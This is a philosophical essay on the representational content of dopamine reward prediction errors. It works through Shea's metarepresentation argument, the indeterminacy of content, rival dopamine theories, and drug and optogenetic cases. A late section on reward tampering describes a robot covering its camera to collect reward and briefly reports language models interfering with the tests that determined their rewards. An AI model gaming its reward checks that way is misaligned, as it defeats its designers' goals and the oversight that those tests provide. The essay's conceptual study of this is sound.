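The update step treats every δ in the same way, so a δ of 0.5 might mean only *raise the estimate by 0.05*. (Some theorists similarly treat valence as a command, such as "more of this!", though Carruthers argues against them in *On Valence*.) Reading δ as a pure command would not by itself avoid Shea's conclusion that it is a metarepresentation. His test allows satisfaction conditions as well as correctness conditions, and the animal satisfies this command only if one of its representations comes to represent a larger reward.

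The faulty learner gives a reason to keep the indicative half, because it obeys each command perfectly and still overestimates the reward. If δ were only a command, no signal would have been false. We could instead call the commands bad and say the subtraction step should not have issued them. But by the standard that explains past successes, a command to raise the estimate by 0.05 is good when the estimate is 0.5 below the feedback. Someone could accept that standard and deny that it is part of the signal's content, but little of the disagreement would remain.

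By the definitions in Shea's 2018 book, δ has both indicative and imperative content, which he calls descriptive and directive to avoid confusion with the grammar of sentences. A signal has imperative content if its producing some condition helps explain how the system performs its task functions. It has indicative content if the explanation depends on a condition holding when the signal occurs, but not on the signal having produced that condition. The second part of this definition prevents every command from also counting as a report. A state that directs an animal to get sugar makes it more likely that the animal gets sugar, but it does not represent that this is happening. δ meets the imperative definition because it produces the rise in the estimate, and the indicative one because that rise would not have helped without the gap that was already there.

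According to Shea, Millikan's later work also requires that a system following a pure command be able to detect when it has done what was commanded, and then stop. The update step cannot do this, because it changes the estimate once and never checks the result. By Millikan's standard, δ is therefore not a pure command. Shea rejects the condition because it would require the system to have a separate indicative representation to compare with the command.

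A signal's indicative and imperative content can generally be separated only if a consumer can respond to the same signal in more than one way. One of Shea's case studies is an experiment by Mante and colleagues, in which the correct choice depends on the colour of a display in some trials and on its motion in others. An early state in the prefrontal cortex represents both colour and motion. Its content is purely indicative, because what to do about the colour depends on which kind of trial it is. A later state drives the choice of left or right, and its content is purely imperative.

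A reward learner would move in this direction if its learning rate varied. A δ of 0.5 might then produce a large revision when payoffs had recently been changing and a small one when they had been steady. The learner would move further if it could also use δ to decide whether to try other levers, or could disregard an error it had reason to think was a fluke. The use of δ would then depend on what else the learner represented, and no single revision would be part of δ's content.

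A signal can gain indicative content from a second consumer even if the first consumer's use of it doesn't change. When a motor command is about to raise a person's right arm, muscles in the legs and pelvis tense to keep the body balanced. Shea argues that the command therefore also represents that the arm will soon be up. Dopamine neurons broadcast their signal, so other mechanisms might likewise rely on it as evidence that an outcome was better than expected, without revising any estimate.

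Artiga objects that, on Millikan's theory, every signal would have imperative content. However many responses a consumer can make, we can combine them into one instruction, such as *revise a lot, or revise a little, or try another lever*. Shea replies that a list like this is unlikely to explain why the system does well, so on his account it is not part of the content. He thinks Millikan could give a similar reply.

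### Could the signal be about the reward alone?

On a deflationary reading, the content of δ does not refer to any representation. The recordings count against the crudest version, on which δ represents the size of the reward, because the same reward can produce a burst, a dip or no change. This version also fails to explain why the updates work. If δ were the reward itself and each update added a tenth of it to the estimate, a steady reward of 1 would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.7, and eventually past 1 without stopping.

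A better version is that δ represents the reward as larger or smaller than average. The psychologist Josef Perner makes a comparable point about animals that seem to judge their own uncertainty, suggesting that they may only be judging that a task is difficult. Langland-Hassan discusses this point at length in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*. Such a judgement depends on the animal's abilities, just as "This room is hot" depends on the speaker's state, but nobody takes that remark to be about the speaker's mind. Similarly, a signal meaning *that was an unusually good reward* could depend on the animal's expectations without being about them.

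On Shea's theory, we can test this reading by asking what explains the success of the updates. The two readings agree when the estimate equals the true average and differ when the estimate is wrong, which is when learning matters. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0.8 on average, the animal's estimate is 0.5, and this time the reward is 0.7. The reward is below average but above the estimate, so δ is 0.2 and the estimate rises to 0.52, closer to the truth. If δ represented the difference from the average, it should have been −0.1, and the estimate would have fallen to 0.49. Over many trials, these differences would cancel out, and the estimate would stay near 0.5 instead of rising to 0.8. The updates are useful because of how the reward relates to the animal's own estimate.

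### Content or vehicle

A more stubborn deflationist can accept that δ concerns the estimate but deny that it concerns what the estimate means. On this view, δ is only a correction to a physical state, such as a command to strengthen a set of connections between neurons, so it would fail Shea's test, as the remark about the dot-matrix printer does.

The philosopher Joëlle Proust takes a similar view of what she calls noetic feelings, such as a feeling of confidence. Langland-Hassan describes the relevant experiments. In one, an animal must touch the longest of nine lines on a screen. A correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one brings a delay, but the animal can also opt out for a smaller reward. Rhesus macaques and dolphins have adjusted their opting out to the difficulty of such tasks, but capuchin monkeys and pigeons have not. In some studies, animals kept using the option sensibly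 with new kinds of stimuli, so they were not simply associating it with features of the old ones.

Carruthers holds that metacognition requires thoughts about one's own mind that use concepts such as *belief*, so on his view success at these tasks may not show metacognition. Proust thinks it can, arguing that noetic feelings let an animal monitor its own cognitive states without such concepts or metarepresentation, because the feelings represent properties of the vehicle and not its content.

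Langland-Hassan objects that Proust explains the feelings with a computational model, which materials other than neurons could implement. So the later stages of the model should represent the values that earlier stages compute, not neural properties. The objection isn't conclusive, since a signal in those later stages could represent one physical property in brains and another in silicon.

Differences of scale make a stronger case for δ. Suppose a brain represents each unit of expected reward with 10 spikes per second and each unit of received reward with 20. An expectation of 1 and a reward of 0.5 then both produce 10 spikes per second. If the error signal represented a difference in activity, it should be zero. But the signal that helps the animal is −0.5, because the estimate is too high. The deflationist could say that the signal represents a weighted difference, with the second rate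 counting half as much as the first. But those weights are right only because of the amounts of reward that the two rates represent. Shea allows that some internal signals represent states that have no content, but he argues that the learning algorithm here includes a stage that compares expected and received reward.

The error signal may be a better candidate for metarepresentation than the feelings that Proust and Carruthers disagree about. In the online discussion *How does metacognition work?*, a commenter suggests to Proust that the two theories are closer than they look, because on both, people have no direct access to the content of their mental states and infer it from sensory cues. The subtraction step, however, takes the estimate itself as an input rather than inferring it from cues.

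Some of the disagreement may also be about what "metarepresentation" means. Proust (2019) takes a metarepresentation to refer to the meaning of a proposition, and it is unclear whether a stored number would qualify. Shea's test requires only that the other representation have content.

Langland-Hassan worries instead that if representing the content of one's own states is enough for metacognition, even without concepts, far too much will count as metacognitive. The brain controls movement by making unconscious predictions and comparing them with results, so swatting a fly or jumping rope would qualify. He fears that this loses sight of what the research was meant to explain, an animal's awareness of its own mind, although he calls the question delicate. His worry is a reason not to treat metarepresentation as a kind of self-knowledge, but Shea's argument does not need to treat it that way.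 A rat could have a signal that represents an error in its expectations without knowing that it has expectations.

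## Which content a reward prediction error has

Shea gives δ a specific content, the difference between one reward and one stored estimate. Other contents fit much of the same evidence, and a theory of content may not provide a good way to choose between them. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem and have mostly discussed it using frogs as the example.

### The frog

On Millikan's theory, the visual state that makes a frog snap means *food*, and on Neander's it means *small, dark, moving thing*. The frog mostly snaps at flies, so *fly* is a third candidate.

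Natural selection does not obviously favour one of these. Say the state occurs 100 times, 90 times because of a fly, worth one unit of energy, and 10 times because of a drifting seed, worth nothing. If the state is a fly detector, the frog has had 90 hits worth one unit each and 10 worthless false alarms. If it detects small, dark, moving things, the frog has had 100 hits worth 0.9 units on average. The total is 90 units either way, and selection depends only on the total. Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* gives a more general version of this argument, using an imaginary creature that eats orange, round things, most of which are peaches.

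Martínez places the candidate contents on a scale from what the state detects most reliably, at the low end, to what accounts for the benefit, at the high end. A theory that favours the low end may conclude that the state represents a shadow on the retina or the activity of a few neurons. At the high end, even *food* is not quite enough, because eating helped the frog's ancestors only when the food was free of poison and no predator was about to strike. This moves the content towards *something good for the frog*.

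### A fair coin

The most revealing case for δ is the one that caused trouble for Papineau's formula. The reward is 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the estimate is already 0.5, the correct average. If the learning rate is so small that the estimate hardly moves, every trial produces a δ of +0.5 or −0.5.

δ is true on every trial if it means that *this reward differs from the estimate by that amount*, but false on every trial if it means that *the estimate is inaccurate*, because the estimate is exactly right. This case is not unusual, since prediction errors continue whenever rewards vary at random, even after the learner has learned all it can.

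The two readings also differ earlier in learning. With an estimate of 0.2, δ is +0.8 after a reward and −0.2 after no reward, but the estimate is 0.3 too low in both cases. As a report on the estimate's accuracy, +0.8 is too large and −0.2 has the wrong sign, but their average equals the shortfall of 0.3. A single δ is therefore noisy evidence about the estimate's accuracy, but not an accurate report of it.

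De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, draws a similar distinction for the reward itself. On this view, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind tries to estimate, much as signals from the retina are evidence about how far away an object is. If δ is only evidence, it makes sense for the update step to use a tenth of it, whereas if δ gave the estimate's true inaccuracy, the learner would do better to correct all of it at once.

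There are other candidates, and replacing the sugar in the reward with calorie-free saccharin separates some of them.

| Candidate content of δ = +0.5 | Coin toss pays in sugar | Coin toss pays in saccharin |
|---|---|---|
| The reward exceeded the estimate by 0.5 | True | True, if sweetness is the reward |
| The estimate is too low | False | False, if it is an estimate of sweetness |
| Things are going better than expected | True of this trial | Depends on what counts as better |
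| The animal gained more nourishment than expected | True | False |
| Revise the estimate upward | Carried out | Carried out |

The content *things are going better than expected* suits temporal-difference learning, where δ was 0.22 when the learner moved, without reward, from a situation it valued at 0.5 to one it valued at 0.8. But the estimate of 0.8 may be wrong. If the new situation is really worth 0.3, its discounted value is 0.27, so the learner's prospects are worse than it expected and a signal with this content is false. The signal would still be true if it meant only that *the new estimate, after discounting, is higher than the old one*.

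### How the theories choose

A consumer-based theory identifies the condition that explains the update step's past successes, which depends on what counts as a success. If each update had to bring the estimate closer to the true average, the condition would be that the estimate was too low. If success belongs to the whole series of updates, the explanation is that δ matched the gap between the latest reward and the estimate each time. Millikan's definition of a Normal explanation gives a reason to prefer the second answer, because such an explanation cites conditions that held across as many of the successful cases as possible. Throughout successful learning, δ matched the latest gap, but the estimate was often not wrong in the direction that δ indicated.

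The theory has more trouble with nourishment. It already favours nourishment over sweetness as the content, and nothing so far rules out content further up Martínez's scale. Millikan answers that the producer must also have a way of making the signal correspond to its content. She discusses male hoverflies, which chase shadows of about the right size and speed for a female. Neander had objected that the chase helps only if the female is fertile, so on Millikan's theory the male's signal should mean *fertile female*. Millikan replied that the male's visual system picks up no sign of fertility.

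Martínez argues that this does not exclude fertility. Suppose 1% of passing objects are females and 80% of females are fertile. If the male's signal raises the chance of a female to 50%, it also raises the chance of a fertile female from 0.8% to 40%. The signal therefore carries information about fertility even though the male cannot tell fertile females from infertile ones. By the same reasoning, δ carries information about nourishment as long as most sweet things are nourishing, even though the animal's taste receptors also respond to saccharin.

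On a producer-based theory such as Neander's, the signal's content depends on what the subtraction step was selected for responding to. The step can respond to the latest reward but not to the long-run average, so the theory also rules out *the estimate is too low*. It also makes sweetness a better candidate than nourishment. It is less clear whether the theory can exclude the neurons that supply the step's inputs, because the step might equally have been selected for responding to them. Neander's condition for excluding the nearest cause works well for light and the object that reflects it, but it does not determine which link in the chain from sugar through taste receptors to neurons is the content.

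An information-based theory compares probabilities. Suppose half the levers in a box pay out 90% of the time and half pay out 10% of the time, and the animal starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. A positive δ on its first press raises the probability that the estimate is too low from 50% to 90%, and makes it certain that this reward exceeded the estimate. If content is assigned by the strongest correlation, the signal would therefore be about this reward. But the same rule tends to favour content about the brain states nearest the signal.

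All three approaches therefore provide reasons that do not seem contrived for rejecting the claim that δ reports an inaccurate estimate, but they provide no equally good way to decide what the reward is.

Martínez proposes that the creature's state represents a cluster of properties and the process that holds them together, rather than one property from the scale. Being orange and round goes with being nourishing because peaches reproduce, so the state's content is *peach*. The frog's state would presumably mean *fly*. The proposal is harder to apply to δ, because food, water, warmth and mates can all be rewarding, and no single natural process holds their properties together.

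### Is the indeterminacy harmless?

We may not need to choose between contents that explain the same behaviour. One biologist might say that a rat returned to a lever because the drink was sweeter than expected, and another that the drink was more nourishing than expected. Where sweetness and nourishment go together, both biologists will predict the same lever presses, and it seems to matter little which of them is right. Martínez accepts that some contents are indeterminate, as when a concept is vague, but argues that the indeterminacy in teleosemantic theories goes far beyond this.

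The case of saccharin shows the limits of the reply. Both biologists can predict that the rat will keep pressing for saccharin, but they disagree about whether the rat's error signals are false. The indeterminacy doesn't hinder predictions of behaviour, but it leaves unsettled when the signal misrepresents, which a theory of content is largely meant to determine.

With the fair coin, if δ meant that the estimate was inaccurate, a fully trained learner with no fault would misrepresent on every trial. We could then no longer explain its success by saying that it represented things correctly. It is therefore more important in this case that the theories can rule this content out.

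### Errors about more than reward

All these candidates assume that dopamine neurons signal something close to the standard δ. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call this resemblance "likely one of the most replicated findings in all of neuroscience". They also expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference framework significantly or to abandon it. The rival accounts support different contents and, unlike the *fly* and *food* interpretations, often predict different patterns of firing.

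One rival view is that dopamine signals errors in predictions of any kind. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented rats with pairs of neutral cues. Cue B always came after A, and D always came after C, with no food involved. They measured dopamine release in two parts of the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Every cue produced a peak in dopamine release at first. The peaks shrank with repetition, but they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict.

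In another group of rats, the researchers later reversed the order of the cues, and the response to B and D returned at once. In a third group they swapped the second cues, so that D came after A and B after C. The response to B and D rose again, more slowly, although all the cues were familiar by then and each still came in its usual position. Novelty and habituation do not explain this. When B later came to predict food, the same recording sites showed ordinary reward prediction errors.

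The experiment involved no reward, so these signals are unlikely to have meant *the reward exceeded the estimate*. The results better support *this is not the cue that was predicted*, or the more general *something differed from its prediction*. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (2024) notes related findings in rats and humans, whose dopamine neurons respond when an expected reward is replaced by a different one of equal value, even though the standard δ would be zero.

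An experiment on monkeys, however, favours a content about reward. *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* (2021) reports that Grohn and colleagues usually gave the monkeys either one drop of juice or three, with equal chance, which is close to the fair coin. On rare occasions they gave two drops, which was surprising but no better or worse than average. The researchers found a signal for this neutral surprise in the prefrontal cortex, but not in the striatum or in the midbrain area that contains many of the dopamine neurons.

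*Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024) argues that a broader notion of prediction error can deal with several difficulties, including responses to sensory features and the way dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward, though it grants that other findings remain difficult to explain. A broader error also creates a problem for the consumer, because a single burst that means only *something differed from its prediction* does not indicate which prediction to revise.

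### Many errors at once

The signal could be more specific if different neurons carried different errors. Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in mice that ran through a virtual maze and had to turn towards the side where they had seen more towers. The neurons responded similarly to reward, but before the mouse reached it, the activity of some varied with the mouse's position, some with its direction of view and some with the towers.

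Several groups have since proposed models in which each neuron computes the error for its own part of the prediction. Suppose the towers a mouse has seen contribute 0.6 to its expected reward and its position contributes 0.2. A reward of 1 arrives, so the overall error is 0.2. If one neuron handles the towers, another handles position, and each receives half of the reward signal, the tower neuron computes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and the position neuron computes 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The errors add up to 0.2, but the tower neuron fires less even though the reward was larger than expected.

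If that neuron's content were *the reward was worse than expected*, the content would be false. We could say instead that the neuron represents an error in one part of the prediction, or that only the whole group of neurons represents anything. On a consumer-based theory, the answer depends on what receives the signals. If the receiving cells pool the signals before changing any connections, the vehicle is the total, which can have the familiar kind of content, such as *the reward was worse than expected*. If the signals stay separate and each corrects its own part of the prediction, each can have its own content.

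*Correctness is its own reward* (2025) lists this proposal and two others. In the first, the varied signals are gradients that reflect a mismatch between a target and the output of the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. Their content might then be about how to change something rather than about the size of any error. In the second, different neurons carry errors for different parts of the distribution of possible rewards.

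Dabney and colleagues published the main evidence for distributional coding in 2020, and *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022) summarizes it. Each dopamine neuron has a reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a dip to a burst. Neurons differ in their reversal points and in how strongly they weight good surprises against bad ones. Those that weight good surprises more heavily tend to have higher reversal points. Researchers could recover the distribution of rewards, not only its average, from the whole group of neurons.

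With the fair coin, a channel that gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones will settle at an estimate of 0.75, where the upward and downward pushes balance. A channel with the opposite weighting will settle at 0.25. If a reward of 0.5 then arrives, the optimistic channel has an error of −0.25 and the pessimistic one an error of +0.25. These signals contradict each other if both represent how the reward compares with what the animal expected, but both are true if each represents how the reward compares with its own channel's estimate.

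*Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a code for the average alone would not produce this systematic variety. A neuron that seems optimistic might, however, merely respond more strongly to the look of a particular cue. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) tested this in another brain region, the anterior cingulate cortex, and found that neurons that were optimistic with one set of images tended to be optimistic with another (correlation 0.41).

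The zero point may also depend on where the signal goes. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* (2020) found that dopamine signals in the outer part of the dorsal striatum changed from negative to positive at smaller rewards than elsewhere. In simulations based on recorded neurons, *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024) found that cells projecting to this region would underestimate rewards, and so would release dopamine even for a fully predicted one. That release would be a false alarm by the standard δ, but it could be correct on a consumer-based theory if the region works best with low estimates.

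### Looking back for causes

On the most radical proposal, the dopamine signal is not an error in predicting reward. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, suggest that when something important happens, such as a reward, animals learn by looking back to work out whether a cue has come before such events more often than chance would explain. On their account, dopamine signals that an event is a "meaningful causal target", one whose cause is worth learning.

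The researchers ran eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. In the simplest, mice with no experience of experiments received drops of sugar solution at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience in every mouse. If dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the response should be largest at the start and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were not slowly discovering that they liked sugar.

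In another test, a sound came three seconds before the sugar. Once the mice had learned this, the researchers permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds. A temporal-difference learner should show a dip when no sugar comes at three seconds, but the researchers saw none. Jeong and colleagues concede that the temporal-difference account might fit this result under a different assumption about how mice divide time into situations, but they complain that the freedom to choose such assumptions makes the account hard to refute.

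In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), mice learned that an odour was followed by water 75% of the time. One group then received extra water without warning, while another received the same amount of extra water after a new odour. The original odour now came before only half of the rewards in both groups, so if the mice judged it by how often it had preceded rewards, their response to it should have fallen equally. Licking and dopamine responses to the original odour both fell in the group that had no warning. In the other group, licking held steady and the dopamine response fell only a little.

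A temporal-difference learner can reproduce this if it also learns a value for the wait between trials. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the odour brings less of an improvement. But the result depends on how the learner represents the wait. A version with perfect timing wrongly predicted a fall in both groups. δ is always relative to an estimate for some situation, so deciding what δ is about involves deciding which situations the mouse distinguishes.

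*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the mice may have treated the two odours as alike because both led to water. If so, every reward still followed an odour of the same general kind for the mice that were given a warning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn more from each pairing of cue and reward when rewards are further apart. Total learning over a fixed period does not depend on the number of pairings, as a retrospective model predicts but standard trial-by-trial models do not.

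If the retrospective account is right, a burst of dopamine means something like *the cause of this event is worth learning*. The burst would be about the event rather than an estimate the animal holds, so dopamine would no longer support Shea's case for a represented error. The account also includes prediction errors about how often events occur, but those would need their own vehicle and consumer.

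## When an error signal is itself wrong

If δ represents the gap between the latest reward and the stored estimate, it must be possible for δ to be false. A false δ should help explain what Shea calls "something going wrong in some way downstream". But a false signal is only one of several reasons learners acquire bad estimates.

### Four places where learning can fail

On each trial, an event delivers a reward, and the learner registers its size, compares that size with the estimate to get δ, and uses δ to update the estimate. Suppose a lever normally delivers a reward of 1 and the estimate is 0.5. If every step works, δ is 0.5 and the estimate rises to 0.55. The table gives an example of a fault at each step.

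| Point of failure | Example | δ | New estimate | Is δ false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The lever jams and pays nothing | −0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| Registration | The lever pays 1, but the learner registers 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.51 | Yes, if δ is about the reward itself |
| Comparison | A fault adds 0.2 to the difference | 0.7 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Response | A drug blocks the update step | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

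The jammed lever makes the estimate worse, but δ is true because the reward did fall 0.5 short. The trial was a misleading sample of the rewards the lever delivers. δ is also true when a drug blocks the update step.

An error in registering the reward is harder to classify. The comparison subtracts correctly from the registered amount, so δ is true if it is about that amount and false if it is about the actual reward. A consumer-based theory favours the view that δ is about the actual reward, because updates helped in the past only when the registered amount matched what the animal had received.

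Research on cocaine suggests that real brains can fail at more than one of these points. *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* (Neuroscience News) describes a study in which people with cocaine addiction had weaker neural signals of prediction error. The deficit came from how their brains encoded the reward they received, not the reward they expected, which suggests a fault in registration. *Featured Paper of the Month* (US National Institute on Drug Abuse, 2019) describes rats that had been giving themselves cocaine. When an expected reward failed to arrive, their dopamine neurons did not reduce their firing as they should have. The comparison may have been faulty, or it may have used too low a value for the expected reward. But if the rats had stopped expecting much, the unreduced firing would have been correct.

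### An error that learning cannot cancel

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine levels chemically, whatever the animal expected. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built this effect into the temporal-difference formula by adding a term, D, for the dopamine that the drug supplies. Without discounting and the value of later situations, the formula becomes

δ = max(r − V + D, D)

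where r is the reward, V is the estimate, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities in brackets. Suppose r and V are both 0.5 and D is 0.2. An ordinary learner would have an error of zero and stop learning. Here δ is 0.2, so the estimate rises to 0.52. At the next dose r − V + D is only 0.18, but δ cannot fall below D, so it is 0.2 again. Every dose adds 0.02 to the estimate. After 100 doses it stands at 2.5, five times the reward that the drug actually gives, and it will go on rising.

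The estimate climbs without limit because δ cannot fall below D. If the drug only added 0.2 to the ordinary error, the estimate would stop at 0.7, where a true difference of −0.2 would cancel the addition.

If the animal can also get food worth 1 and has learned its value correctly, then after 26 doses it values the drug more than the food, although the food is twice as rewarding. In Redish's simulations, the learner became more likely to choose the drug as it gained experience, though it could still choose a large enough alternative reward instead. Raising the price also reduced consumption of the drug less than consumption of natural rewards.

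Counting the extra dopamine as a reward would not make every signal true. If the drug were therefore worth 0.7, the first δ of 0.2 would be true, but δ is still 0.2 when the estimate has reached 2.5. For every signal to be true, the reward would have to stay 0.2 above the estimate as the estimate grows. On any fixed measure of the reward, the estimate eventually exceeds the reward, and a positive δ then has the wrong sign.

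In the brain, where the fault lies depends on what we take the vehicle to be. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine after neurons release it, so the neurons' firing could be correct while the dopamine level in the striatum is too high. A consumer-based theory would probably treat the dopamine as the vehicle, because the receiving cells respond to it rather than directly to the firing.

### Testing the drug model

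Redish's model predicts that blocking should not occur when the reward is a drug. In blocking, a tone that already predicts a reward prevents an animal from learning about an added light. If a drug produces a positive δ however well the animal predicts it, the animal should learn about the light too.

The early tests went against the model, as Redish (2021) acknowledges in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler found in 2007 that rats did show blocking with cocaine. In 2010 Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The results did not fit the model, under which the remaining lever should have gained value because every dose adds some. A learner that compared each dose with its expectation would instead have lowered its estimate of the lever's value.

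In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argue that cocaine was a poor choice of drug for the test. Cocaine inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons while raising dopamine levels, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts that are thought to carry the error. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. Some rats first learned that one cue came with the reward, while the others received the cue and the reward separately. All the rats then received a second cue with the reward. Finally, they could press one lever that turned on the second cue or another that did nothing.

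With food, rats that had no earlier predictor made 69% of their presses on the lever for the second cue, compared with 59% for rats that had one, which is the usual blocking effect. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%. This is only weak evidence that blocking was absent, because the difference between the food and nicotine results was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Neither nicotine group clearly preferred the lever for the second cue, so these rats may have learned little about it with or without an earlier predictor. Seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue made 74% of their presses on the lever for the second. Redish takes this as support for the model in the minority of animals that overvalue drugs, but seven rats are too few to establish it.

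Redish had already called it "highly unlikely" that values grow without limit. In an alternative simulation, dopamine became 1% less effective with each dose, which kept the values finite. Dezfouli and colleagues revised the model in *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) by raising the baseline for reward after long exposure to the drug. Their version predicts blocking with cocaine.

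An error signal can be false even when blocking occurs. Suppose the reward is 0.5 and a drug only adds 0.2 to the ordinary error. The estimate settles at 0.7 and δ falls to zero, so the animal learns nothing about a new cue, although the correct δ would be −0.2. The blocking experiments with cocaine therefore count against an error that never goes away, but they are compatible with a false one. Even so, in 2025 *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* still described a persistent error as a leading hypothesis about why drug cues trigger such strong reactions.

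### Producing a false error with light

Drugs have many effects besides the one on dopamine. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested the error signal more directly by using optogenetics in a blocking experiment, which Keiflin and Janak (2015) describe in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*. Rats first learned that a sound predicted sugar. The researchers then presented a visual cue together with the sound before the same sugar. Normally the sound would have blocked learning about the visual cue.

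The researchers activated dopamine neurons in one group of rats while they consumed the sugar, and in a control group between trials. Later they presented the visual cue without sugar or stimulation. Rats from the first group went to where the sugar used to arrive, while the control rats responded little. Dopamine stimulation had restored the blocked learning, but only when it coincided with the reward. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers stimulated the neurons when an expected reward did not arrive. The rats were slower to stop responding, as expected if the stimulation masked a negative error.

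If the stimulation sets δ to 0.5 when the sugar is exactly what the rat expected, then δ is false. But the rat might enjoy the stimulation, in which case sugar plus stimulation would be better than expected.

*Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Millard, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this. Rats could press one lever for food and another for one second of dopamine stimulation. At 20 pulses per second, which is close to the natural firing rate during a prediction error, the rats worked for the stimulation only while every press delivered it. When each reward required an average of five presses, and then ten, they kept working for food but not for the stimulation. At 50 pulses per second, an unnaturally high rate, they worked hard for both.

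Stimulation at 20 pulses per second was still enough to restore blocked learning in nine other rats. The researchers then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with a chemical that causes nausea, and the rats responded less to the cue they had learned about. Evidently they had learned that the cue predicted that particular food. A false error signal about the food would teach them this, but it is harder to explain if they had merely enjoyed the stimulation. However, the groups were small, and this weaker stimulation had some value to the rats, because they poked their noses into a hole many times when every poke earned it.

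A defender of producer-based theories could say that the rat's brain didn't misrepresent anything, because the comparison never produced this signal. Similarly, no vervet gives a false alarm when researchers play a recorded eagle call. But the monkeys that hear the recording look up as they would for a real call, and looking up doesn't help them because there is no eagle, just as when a vervet gives a false alarm. On a consumer-based theory, that makes the recorded call false, and the rat's signal is false for the same kind of reason.

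### Tampering with the reward

A learner may also interfere with its own reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 whenever its camera detects no dirt on the floor. If it covers the camera expecting a reward of 0.5, it receives 1, so δ is 0.5 and its estimate for covering the camera rises. After many repetitions, the estimate is close to 1 and δ is close to zero. The robot then predicts its rewards almost perfectly even though the floor is very dirty.

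Researchers in AI safety call this reward tampering. If the robot left the camera alone and swept the dirt under a rug, it would be exploiting a badly chosen reward without changing how the reward is produced. In 2025 AI developers reported that language models in training had sometimes interfered with the tests that determined their rewards instead of solving the task, and the problem persisted into 2026.

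Whether the robot misrepresents anything depends on what its reward signal represents. If the signal is only a quantity that the robot learns to predict, it has no content that could be false. δ then correctly represents the reward as larger than the estimate, and the failure is that the reward does not match the designers' goal. If the signal has the function of indicating a clean floor, it is false whenever the camera is covered and the floor is dirty. δ could still be true if it concerns only the size of the signal, but it would be false if it represented the floor as cleaner than expected.

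The designers installed the camera so that the reward signal would indicate a clean floor, which supports the view that it does. Their intentions do not settle the content of δ, because the designers may have reused a standard learning routine that works with any number as its reward. Such a routine performs its function when it predicts that number, whether or not the floor gets cleaned.

If the robot instead tampered with δ, fixing it at 0.5, its estimate would rise by 0.05 on every trial and never settle, much as in Redish's model. The signal would be false whenever the true difference was not 0.5, and the estimate would end up inaccurate. A robot that tampers with its reward can still have a true error signal and an accurate estimate.

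### Errors that the agent can detect

An observer can see that the robot has failed, but nothing in the robot's learning loop registers the failure. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) makes content depend on what the agent itself can detect and correct. On this theory, if the agent revised a representation at all, properly functioning error correction would probably lead the representation to track some property of the agent's environment better, and that property is its content.

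In one of Buckner's examples, an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. From past experience it expects quacking and feathers, and when it finds neither, it gives more weight to features that decoys lack. Its representation is already about ducks, because repeated corrections would bring the representation closer to tracking ducks. Similarly, when Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger and called it a "big kitty", her concept was already about cats, and she would soon learn to tell cats from tigers.

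On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a frog that goes on snapping at pellets forever has no content of the kind the theory describes. Buckner allows that the frog may have simpler content from natural selection, and that basic associative learning can provide simple content too. The theory is meant for a more flexible level built on these.

Buckner illustrates how the correction works with Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus. A network receives a stream of sensory information, predicts what will come next and compares the prediction with what arrives. It then uses the difference to adjust its connections. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input, so it cannot store every pattern separately. It has to group patterns that predict the same things and separate those that predict different things. Over time, its groups tend to match features that regularly occur together, such as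 those of ducks.

This partly meets Wu's demand that misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation. A mistake about the decoy produces an error, which changes how the agent will respond next time. Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski have proposed a related account, which requires only that the agent can detect the error. Buckner also requires a disposition to revise the representation so that the error becomes less likely.

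The theory concerns the representations of whole agents, and Buckner contrasts it with Shea's account of components such as δ. If we extend it to stored estimates anyway, we get different results for the three cases. A rat whose estimate is wrong because of dopamine stimulation can correct it, because the estimate will fall if the visual cue keeps appearing without sugar. Redish's drug user cannot correct its estimate while it keeps taking the drug, since each dose makes the estimate less accurate. If content were simply whatever learning leads to, we could not call the drug user's estimate a mistake.

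Buckner would presumably answer that the drug prevents error correction from functioning properly. But something must determine what counts as proper functioning, and the obvious candidates are evolution and design. The forward-looking theory therefore seems to rely partly on facts about the past.

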